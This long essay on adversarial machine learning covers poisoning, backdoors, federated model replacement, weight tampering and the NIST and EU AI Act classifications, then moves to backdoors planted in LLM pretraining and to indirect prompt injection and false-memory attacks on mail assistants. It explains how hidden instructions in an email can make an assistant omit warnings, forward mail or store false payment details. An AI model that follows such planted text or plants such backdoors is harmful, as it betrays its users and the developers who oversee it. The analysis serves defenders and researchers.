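Simulated frauds and caps on user reports would do little against a flood of decoys, because the detector may already be classifying every case correctly. The defender has to change how investigators handle the alerts. If 900 decoys come from a few devices, investigators can treat them as one case and return to the other 109 alerts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* found that signs of a suspicious device, such as several accounts sharing one, were the best of the weak signals it tested for the top-up fraud, although they were not directly connected with stolen cards. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* likewise argues that a whole attack can be easier to detect than a single payment.

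Investigators could also rank alerts by the money at risk, so that €1 decoys do not displace a €1,000 fraud. To counter mailbox floods, a bank can send its warnings through an app as well as by email. These measures are plausible, but nobody has tested them against deliberate floods the way Paladini and colleagues tested their defense against poisoning.

### How common are these attacks?

Zeng and colleagues put worldwide losses from card fraud at $33.4 billion in 2024, but that figure includes every kind of fraud, so it doesn't show how much involved an attempt to mislead a detector. A successful evasion also looks much like an ordinary fraud that the detector happened to miss.

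Whether an attack is reported also depends on how easy it is to see. A mail provider can notice a sudden wave of "not spam" reports, but slow poisoning through a few accepted transfers may go unnoticed. There are four recorded attempts against Gmail and no recorded case of the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated, but this does not show that false reports are the more common method. Even in the top-up fraud, the platform had labels for only about 10% of the users that its new system flagged.

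One piece of evidence suggests that careful disguise is unusual in card fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to consider the cardholder's habits before their first payment with a newly stolen card. But that research covered only detected frauds, and a fraud that imitates the cardholder well is less likely to be detected.

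## 2017 to 2025: attackers who control the model, and the official classifications

The spammers who sent false reports to Gmail could influence its filter only through data, because Google trained the filter and kept it on its own computers. Many companies now pay someone else to train a model, download a ready-made one and adapt it, or train one jointly with other companies. Each arrangement gives outsiders a chance to change the model's parameters or code without touching the company's data or the cases that the model later judges.

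### Planting a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The US standards agency NIST, in its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels to one target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and later assigned other images containing the patch to the same class.

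A spammer could do the same to a filter that counts words. The linear filter in the earlier example gave "prize free click" a score of 4.0 and flagged anything above 0. Suppose it learned from 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate emails, none of which contains the made-up word "qzvx". The spammer opens some webmail accounts, sends them 100 harmless messages containing "qzvx", and marks these as legitimate. If the filter adds one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, the new word's weight is

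w = log [(1/10,000) / (101/10,100)] = log .01 = −4.6

Adding "qzvx" to the advertisement now lowers its score from 4.0 to −0.6, so the filter delivers it. The 100 messages make up only 0.5% of the training mail.

Good-word insertion requires the spammer to find words that the filter already trusts, whereas a backdoor makes the filter trust a word that nobody else uses. The filter's error rates on ordinary mail therefore hardly change, so a test on clean mail won't reveal the attack. RONI, the Berkeley group's defense, would probably miss it too, because it rejects emails that make the filter worse on known messages.

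NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Here, "qzvx" has no effect on the filter without the poisoned messages, and the poisoned filter still catches the advertisement if it doesn't contain "qzvx". The attack therefore combines poisoning with something very like evasion, except that the attacker has changed the model beforehand.

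Triggers can take forms other than a patch or a strange word. NIST describes attacks on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and others in which the trigger moves around the image or varies with the input.

### Looking for a backdoor

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished model. Some methods group training examples by how the model represents them internally, since poisoned examples may form a separate group. These methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, so a cautious attacker may poison less of it and accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. According to NIST, two of these methods failed against backdoors planted in malware detectors using only correctly labeled poisoned examples.

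Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer. This is easy with the word-counting filter, because the defender can list the words with the most negative weights and "qzvx" will stand out. A neural network has no such list. The search methods also generally assume a fixed trigger, so they fail if the trigger moves or varies. A third approach trains another classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, but the defender may have to train thousands of example models first.

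A more basic difficulty, shown by Khaddaj and colleagues and cited by NIST, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. If "qzvx" were the name of a new product, a hundred order confirmations containing it would give it the same weight, and the filter should learn it. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but an attacker may be able to design a backdoor that isn't.

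### Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. A hundred banks could train a fraud detector this way without showing each other their customers' payments. But the server can't check the data behind an update.

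Suppose the server adds the average update to each weight. The weight for a payment to a new recipient is +2.0, and a criminal who controls one bank's computer wants it to be −1.0, so that such payments look safe. If the other 99 banks send updates of zero, the criminal sends −300:

2.0 + (99 × 0 − 300)/100 = −1.0

A single client among a hundred can set this weight to any value because nothing limits the size of an update. The criminal can do this without inventing any payments. NIST calls this attack "model boosting" or "model replacement".

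The server could clip updates, for example by treating anything below −0.1 as −0.1 and anything above 0.1 as 0.1. The criminal would then need 3,000 rounds to move the weight by 3, even if the other banks never pushed it back. But clipping also slows legitimate changes. If a new kind of fraud leads every bank to raise the weight by 1, the change takes ten rounds instead of one. NIST reports that clipping usually reduces accuracy and doesn't stop these attacks completely.

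Most other defenses try to identify malicious updates and exclude them. An attacker who knows this can send the most harmful update that still resembles an honest one. NIST adds that attackers usually need to control a large percentage of the clients to make the whole model inaccurate. This presumably applies to servers with some protection, since one client can greatly distort a plain average, as in the example.

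Backdoors planted through updates tend to fade if the attacker's clients stop taking part regularly, because honest updates gradually overwrite them. They last longer in the parameters that honest training changes least.

### Ready-made models

Many developers start with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large amount of data, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived fine-tuning.

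A linear filter shows one reason why. Suppose the buyer fine-tunes it by logistic regression. After each email, the weight of word i changes by

Δwᵢ = η (y − p) xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step, y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, p is the filter's estimate of the probability of spam, and xᵢ is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if not. The buyer's mail never contains "qzvx", so xᵢ is always 0 and the weight stays at −4.6, however much clean mail the buyer uses. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many features, so clean data may weaken a backdoor by accident. NIST describes "latent" backdoors designed to survive when the buyer retrains only the last few layers.

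An attacker can also tamper with the training program. A common technique called dropout temporarily switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. NIST describes an attack that manipulates these random choices to make the finished model worse at recognizing particular classes. The customer's data could be clean, as in the case of the dishonest training company that Cinà and colleagues described.

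NIST considers supply-chain attacks of this kind an open problem. Programmers can often audit open-source software by reading the code, but they may not be able to find a vulnerability hidden in millions of weights. NIST also cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues on provably undetectable backdoors, although it remains unclear whether these are practical. One precaution is to treat any outside model as untrusted and limit the damage its answers could do.

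### Changing stored weights

An attacker may also be able to change a model's weights after training. To save memory, developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, for example as an 8-bit whole number. In the usual format, 00000101 stands for 5, and changing the first bit gives 10000101, or −123. If each unit represents 0.02, this lowers the weight from 0.1 to −2.46. In a spam filter, that could turn a word from weak evidence of spam into strong evidence of legitimate mail.

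One way to change a bit is a rowhammer attack, in which a program repeatedly accesses the same part of memory to disturb neighboring cells. The attacker needs to run this program on the same machine as the model. NIST's glossary describes rowhammer only as a way to learn secrets stored in memory, but it works by changing bits, so it can also corrupt weights.

Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, can activate an attack. Suppose a downloaded filter has weights of 1.4 for each of "prize", "free" and "click" and a constant of −4.0. An email with all three words scores 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2, so the filter flags it. If the user rounds the weights and constant to whole numbers, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the filter delivers the email. NIST cites a similar result for language models, in which the full version appeared harmless and the quantized version was harmful.

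A supplier can publish a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. This protects buyers against tampering during the download. It doesn't help if the supplier built in the backdoor, or if the harmful behavior appears only after rounding.

The evidence for attacks on models comes almost entirely from research. NIST gives three documented cases of real poisoning, which targeted Gmail, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Users corrupted Tay in less than a day in 2016. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify that family. All three attacks used data that the systems kept learning from, rather than tampering with a model directly. Direct tampering may be rare, but a backdoor that worked well could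 also go unnoticed.

### NIST's six capabilities

In 2019, NIST published an early draft classification, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, which it later replaced with a new series. The March 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones and lists different attacker capabilities for each. For predictive systems, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

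The capabilities are easier to compare with the help of two short formulas:

θ = T(D) and answer = f_θ(x)

A training program T turns labeled examples D into parameters θ, and the resulting model f_θ gives an answer for each new case x.

| Capability | What the attacker can or can't do | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change some examples in D | Data poisoning, including targeted attacks and backdoors |
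| Model control | Change θ, including through malicious updates | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Change x | Evasion, backdoors |
| Label limit | Cannot choose the labels in D | Clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors |
| Source code control | Change T, including the libraries it uses | Backdoors, especially if an outside company does the training |
| Query access | Submit x and see the answer | Black-box evasion, attacks that waste computing power, most privacy attacks |

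Some attacks appear in more than one row because they combine capabilities. A clean-label backdoor, for example, requires control of the training and test data but not of the labels. An attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor without changing the training data, but an input still has to contain the trigger.

"Label limit" is an odd item on this list because it restricts the attacker. A defender who assumed all six capabilities to test the worst case would get the contradiction of an attacker who can change training examples freely but can't choose their labels. It would be clearer to divide training data control into two levels, with and without control of labels.

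Query access is also different, because it changes nothing in D, T or θ. Lowd and Meek's spammer could send 60,000 test messages without altering any weights. But queries can do harm directly by using up the system's computing power, and they can become poisoning if the system learns from them, which is how users corrupted Tay.

NIST's list has no measure of how much the attacker controls. It defines training data control as control of "a subset of the training data", which could be one email or half of them. The scheme that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2014 included the number of cases in each class and the change in class priors. NIST's list omits both, though it covers models, code and queries in more detail.

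### Why NIST calls model tampering "poisoning"

NIST's glossary defines poisoning by its timing, as interference with a model "during its training stage", either through malicious data or by modifying the training process. Under this definition, data poisoning and model poisoning are two versions of one attack. The everyday meaning is narrower. It covers putting something harmful into what a system learns from, but not editing the model's weights.

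The definition fits federated learning, where malicious updates are part of training, and a supplier who trains a backdoor into a model before selling it. It fits a changed bit in a working filter less well, because training has already finished. However, NIST's section on model poisoning describes attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model", which seems to include changes made after training. An attacker who changes the bit uses the capability called model control, but does so during deployment, where NIST's main categories are evasion, privacy attacks and attacks on availability.

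Grouping the two kinds of poisoning together also obscures the fact that they need different repairs. Retraining fixes a model that someone has tampered with if the training data and program are clean, but it produces another bad model if the data are poisoned. A defender who knows only that "poisoning" has occurred can't tell whether to distrust the data or the model file.

### Model parameters and process parameters

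Rios Insua and colleagues also describe attackers who change parameters, but they mean the parameters of the process that produces the cases, such as the share of mail that is spam. These are easy to confuse with the model's parameters when a filter stores its own estimate of that share. An attacker can change either the estimate, which is a parameter of the model, or the real share, which is a parameter of the process.

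Suppose, as in earlier examples, that half of all mail is spam, the filter estimates this fraction correctly, and the right threshold for the likelihood ratio is 9. One attacker floods the system with ordinary spam. Another breaks into the server and changes the stored estimate from .5 to .1.

| | Flood | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of spam | .9 | .5 |
| Filter's estimate | .5 | .1 |
| Filter's threshold | 9 | 81 |
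| Right threshold | 1 | 9 |

Both attacks leave the threshold nine times too high, but they require different responses. Comparing the filter with a backup copy would reveal the tampering, and restoring the backup would fix it. After the flood, the filter still matches its backup, so the defender has to estimate the new share of spam instead. A test on old, labeled mail would also tell the attacks apart, because only the tampered filter would miss more spam than before.

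Model control is therefore not structural in the sense that Rios Insua and colleagues use, because a structural attack changes something that would exist without the model, such as the real share of spam. Model tampering doesn't fit their other categories well. A data-fiddler changes data, and "parallel attacker" covers model tampering only if the term includes almost any decision that harms the defender. NIST's classification has no clear place for an attack on the process.

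### Where a changed class prior would go

Neither NIST's six capabilities nor its index of attacks includes a change in the class prior. A flood of spam could count as training data control if the filter learns from the extra mail. If it doesn't, the nearest capability is testing data control. But NIST describes this as adding perturbations to test samples, and the flood doesn't alter any message. The attacker submits a lot of mail, as someone with query access would, but doesn't need to see how the filter classifies it.

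NIST also discusses detecting unusual, or "out-of-distribution", inputs, meaning data collected at a different time, and possibly under different conditions, from the training data. In a flood of ordinary spam, however, every message may look just like the spam in the training set, and only the proportions are new.

The omission may partly reflect NIST's decision to leave attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks to other classifications. That could explain why the list leaves out a mailbox flood that does harm through volume, but not why it leaves out a changed prior. NIST defines the field as attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. A changed prior fits that definition, because it makes a filter fail by breaking its assumption that new mail comes in the same proportions as old mail.

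On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the March 2025 edition. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, which it calls "agentic SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. It adds an index of attacks on agents, and its abstract still sorts attacks by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until December 18, 2026.

### The European Union's version

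NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be protected against some of the same attacks. Article 15(5), as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, requires measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or "model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than NIST does, as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training". The table below compares the two lists.

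| Attack | NIST | Named in Article 15(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted training examples | Data poisoning | Yes, as data poisoning |
| Backdoor in a model that the buyer fine-tunes | Model poisoning | Yes, as model poisoning |
| Malicious federated update | Model poisoning | Not clearly |
| Changed bit in a working model | Model control | No |
| Disguised input | Evasion | Yes, as model evasion |
| More spam of the same kind | No category | No |

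Attacks that the Act does not name may still fall under it. The same paragraph begins with a general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Changing a bit in a working model would almost certainly qualify. A flood of emails is a harder case, because anyone may send email, and a court would have to decide whether an outdated estimate of the class prior is a vulnerability. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the proposed law, concluded that the requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model. On that reading, a provider might have to consider whether an attacker could fill a review queue, even if the model classifies every case correctly.

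Most spam filters and fraud detectors are outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't mention spam filters. A system that scores loan applicants, like the one in FraudBench, would probably be covered.

The requirement does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies to systems for those uses from December 2, 2027. It applies to high-risk AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I from August 2, 2028.

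## 2023 to 2026: language models that read and remember outside text

Official lists such as NIST's sort attacks partly by stage, assuming that a system is first trained and then used. Language models take in outside text at more points than these two, and an attacker can supply text at any of them. A developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the open web (pretraining), then on fewer, more carefully chosen examples that teach it to follow instructions (post-training). Once in use, the model may search documents while it composes an answer and keep notes for later conversations.

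### Buying a place in the training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an attacker would do it. Many large image collections were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded their own copy of the pictures. If the registration of a listed domain had lapsed, anyone could buy the domain and put different pictures at those addresses.

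For an estimated $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. The attacker could not have changed the captions, because they were part of the dataset's list. Spammers are limited in the same way, since they write the message but don't choose its label.

A second attack targeted the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could change an article just before it was copied and the false version would stay in that copy permanently.

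Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture to counter the first attack, and six of the ten collections they studied adopted such checks. But these checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture. For the second attack, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators had seen them. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale collection at the time.

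### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to then. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

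The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smallest model sizes with half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

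The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack had required the same share of the training data as it did for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
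| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. In one test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

### Why a count can matter more than a share

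The word-counting filter with the planted word "qzvx" shows how this can happen. With k planted messages labeled legitimate and n clean emails in each pile, the word's weight is

w = log [(1/n) / ((k + 1)/(n + k))] = −log(k + 1) + log(1 + k/n)

The last term is close to zero when n is much larger than k. With the spammer's 100 messages, the weight is therefore about −4.6 whether each pile has 10,000 clean emails or 10 million. As in the fine-tuning example, clean mail without the word does not correct the weight.

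The attack on "invoice" is different because ordinary mail keeps adding evidence that the word is legitimate. The attacker needed about 171 messages to make the word count as evidence of spam when each pile held 1,000 clean emails, and would need about 1.7 million if each held 10 million.

This is only an analogy, because a neural network does not keep a separate count for each word. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also offset the extra clean text because they learn more from each example. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, which would not happen to the weight of "qzvx".

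The result doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, whose limit depends on the attacker's share of the examples. That limit concerns the error rate on ordinary cases, which a backdoor barely changes.

The main consequence for defenders is that a larger training set no longer dilutes the attack. Collecting ten times as much web text gives the attacker more places to publish, but the attack still needs about the same number of documents. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents still fails if 25,000 reach it, because 250 get through.

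The study has clear limits. Gibberish is easy to plant and to measure, and the largest model was small compared with the leading models of 2026. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic's summary added that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

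### From a web page to the training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text would get that far if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages, so no real site was affected. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced these comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and about 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

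.034 × .719 × .055 = .0013

or about 0.13% of all pages. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set means trying about 190,000, although that count includes pages with no comments at all. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

Combining the two studies this way probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact.

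### What survives post-training

Two experiments from 2026 disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable once post-training is over.

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

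Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action instead. They trained models that operate a computer by typing commands, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the model download and run an attacker's program. All later training was clean. They gave the finished model 32 tries at each request and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The success rate rose from 13% for a model with 600 million parameters to 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

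The difference may come from what the clean text contains. Plenty of ordinary text discusses Boeing and Airbus, just as ordinary mail mentions invoices, but none of it contains examples of what a model should do after a secret trigger. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the amount of training text.

The high success rate required far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a trigger that the attacker had to place in the model's input, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether success for this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the text.

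Their most successful trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker at deployment. If the victim will supply the trigger, the attacker needs to control only the training data, an exception to NIST's view that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

### Instructions in somebody else's mail

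An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to change what a trained model reads. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or email that the model will read for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early paper on such attacks against real applications.

Suppose a mail assistant summarizes the inbox each morning. Its answer depends on four things:

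answer = f_θ(i, q, r, m)

Here i is the developer's instructions, q is the user's request, r is the outside text the model reads for the task, such as new mail, m is what it has stored from earlier conversations, and θ is its parameters. The developer intends the model to follow i and q and to treat r as material to work on, but the model receives i, q, r and m as one stretch of text. NIST identifies this lack of separate channels as the source of many security problems with language models, and compares it to an older flaw that let attackers insert database commands into web forms.

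An email that contains an instruction for an AI assistant may change what the assistant does for its user. According to NIST, researchers have demonstrated or described attacks that make the assistant give a false summary, hide a source, recommend a fraudulent product, or forward private mail to the attacker. The assistant may also send the same hostile message to everyone in the user's address book, which would make the email a worm.

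In an indirect prompt injection, the user did not ask for the injected instructions and is often the victim, whereas in a direct prompt injection the user is the attacker.

### One answer, many answers, or a lasting memory

The hostile email can do its harm in three ways, which differ mainly in how long the attacker's text stays in use.

In the simplest version, the assistant reads the email once and leaves a warning from the bank out of that morning's summary. The next day's summary is normal if the assistant doesn't read the email again. This resembles evasion because the attacker changes an input at deployment and θ stays the same. A disguised spam message causes only its own misclassification, but this email changes how the assistant treats the bank's message, which the attacker never touched.

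In another version, the company saves the email in a shared document store. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches such a store for passages related to the question and adds them to r. The hostile text then affects every answer for which the program retrieves it. NIST cites research in which adding a single document to a store was enough to cause several kinds of harm.

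Suppose the staff ask 1,000 questions a day and the program retrieves the hostile email for 2% of them. If the model follows the instruction only 8% of the time, the one-time version usually fails. But with 20 retrievals a day, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − .92²⁰ = 81%

Treating each retrieval as an independent try is too simple, because a model that ignores a text once may well ignore it again. But it still shows why a weak instruction does more damage in a store, where it can be retrieved repeatedly, than in a single message.

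In the last version, the assistant writes something from the email into its own memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that stores each interaction as a summary, a list of facts or the original text, depending on its design. This memory lets the assistant recall that a deadline has moved, but it could also store a false new address for the user's accountant and lead the assistant to send the tax papers there a month later. Deleting the email would not help, because the false address would already be in m.

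| | One answer | Document store | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A message | A document in the store | A message that the assistant turns into a note |
| Do the parameters change? | No | No | No |
| Must the attacker's text still be there when the harm happens? | Yes | Yes | No, only the note |
| Who may be affected | One user, once | Everyone who uses the store | Usually one user, repeatedly |
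| How to remove it | Ignore or delete the message | Delete the document | Find and delete the note |
| Shared with evasion | Altered input, unchanged model | Unchanged model | Unchanged model, entry through an ordinary input |
| Shared with poisoning | Almost nothing | Corrupts a collection that later answers rely on | Corrupts what the system has learned about its user |

These versions can occur in sequence. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studied instructions that an assistant finds in a retrieved document, saves to memory and carries out in a later session. It sorted models by the stage at which the attack stopped, since a model may save an instruction without acting on it.

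### How well false memories work

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested the memory version with real mail servers. Each attack was a single email among ordinary ones, and the attacker got no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant stored the false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and later behaved differently because of it.

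The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, a personal assistant running on the model GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked against the defenses Zhang and colleagues tried. These figures may not apply to models released since. The attacker had practiced on a local imitation of such an assistant, much as the bank thief did with a substitute detector. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users don't routinely read what their assistant has stored. That seems realistic, but a user who did might catch the false note.

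*MemPoison* (2026) tested defenses that check each record before saving it to memory, using 1,227 cases and ten families of models. The checks stopped most attacks that relied on one plainly false record. They were unreliable when several harmless-looking records did damage only in combination, or when a record had no effect until a particular situation arose.

The Berkeley group's RONI defense similarly missed focused attacks because their harm appeared only later. In this respect, an assistant's memory is like training data, even though the assistant writes to it during use.

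Success rates also count all false memories equally, so a wrong lunch preference counts as much as a wrong bank account, though only the second would cause a large loss. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) proposes measuring that loss by running the same task with a clean memory and an altered one and comparing the results.

### Hidden instructions already on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed instructions that were worded differently.

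The sites' own operators had written 81% of the instructions, and visitors had written only 2%, for example in comments, so most were not attacks on users by outsiders. In a larger set that included two other sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and 1,500 to influence what the AI would report about someone or something.

The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarized pages containing them. The models complied in up to 8% of tests when they received a page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure. These results are for crude instructions already on the web, most of them copied from a few templates. Zhang and colleagues measured much higher rates using messages written by a program trained to produce them. A defender who relied only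 on the web results would underestimate a determined attacker, but the laboratory results don't show how often such attackers appear.

There are still few reports of real crime. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. In the same month, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a security company's warning that an assistant could store hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and still trust it weeks later. The warning is not evidence that anyone has been a victim of this attack.

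### NIST's capabilities for generative systems

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities for generative systems and six for predictive ones. The last column applies the four generative capabilities to the mail assistant.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | Publish pages that plant a backdoor in the model |
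| Query access | Submit requests to the model | Use the assistant directly and get it to reveal its developer's instructions |
| Resource control | Change material that the model will read while in use | Send the hostile email |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Offer developers a model with a hidden backdoor |

NIST's main addition is resource control, which replaces "testing data control", a term that suited classifiers that judge one case at a time. NIST also adds misuse as a fourth goal, alongside integrity, availability and privacy. Misuse means that the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may produce.

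All three versions of the hostile email begin with resource control, so NIST places "knowledge base poisoning", its term for the document-store version, under indirect prompt injection. Hu and colleagues instead classify attacks on an agent's memory or document store as poisoning, together with attacks on post-training data. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* separates memory attacks from document-store attacks, because an attacker can corrupt a document store without making the agent write anything to its memory. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions that some agents have memory, but its index of attacks has no entry for false memories.

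NIST's web page about the taxonomy lists evasion among the attacks on generative systems, but the index in the taxonomy document lists it only for predictive systems.

### Does the line between training and deployment still help?

The best reason to distinguish changes to a model's parameters from changes to what it reads is that the distinction shows who can repair the damage. If an assistant behaves normally after its owner clears the inbox, the document store and the memory, the attacker changed only what the model reads. If the behavior remains, the fault may be in the parameters, which the owner usually can't repair. A backdoor from pretraining also reaches every product built on the model, while a false memory usually affects only one user.

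An attacker who poisons web pages has to get them past the developer's filters, and their effect on the model has to survive post-training. The attacker may also wait months for the finished model, whereas a hostile email can work the day it is sent.

Older systems could also use one message as both an input to classify and a training example. When an organization retrained the SpamBayes spam filter every week, the filter classified each email first and learned from it later. Researchers could still separate evasion from poisoning by asking whether the email did its harm when the filter classified it or after the filter had learned from it.

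That question works less well for a mail assistant, which is the strongest argument for a new classification. In all three versions, the attack happens at deployment and the parameters stay the same, so a division by stage treats them alike. A defender who therefore assumes the attack is over once the email is gone will leave the false memory in place. The useful precautions for memory, such as checking records before storing them and limiting what any one source can add, come from research on poisoning. A single web page can also be part of an attack at both training and deployment, if one developer trains on it and another's assistant later retrieves it.

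One could keep the old terms by counting anything a system stores and later relies on as training data. The single misleading summary would then remain close to evasion, while attacks on the document store and the memory would count as poisoning, as in Hu and colleagues' grouping. This grouping is better for cleaning up after an attack, because it directs defenders to what the system has stored. NIST's grouping is better for preventing attacks, because all three versions arrive through material that outsiders can change.

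Neither grouping includes how long the attacker's text stays in use or how many people it reaches, and a defender needs to know both. A mail assistant could store the source of every memory. A user who found a hostile email could then delete the memories from it, and the company could search for other assistants that had read the same message.
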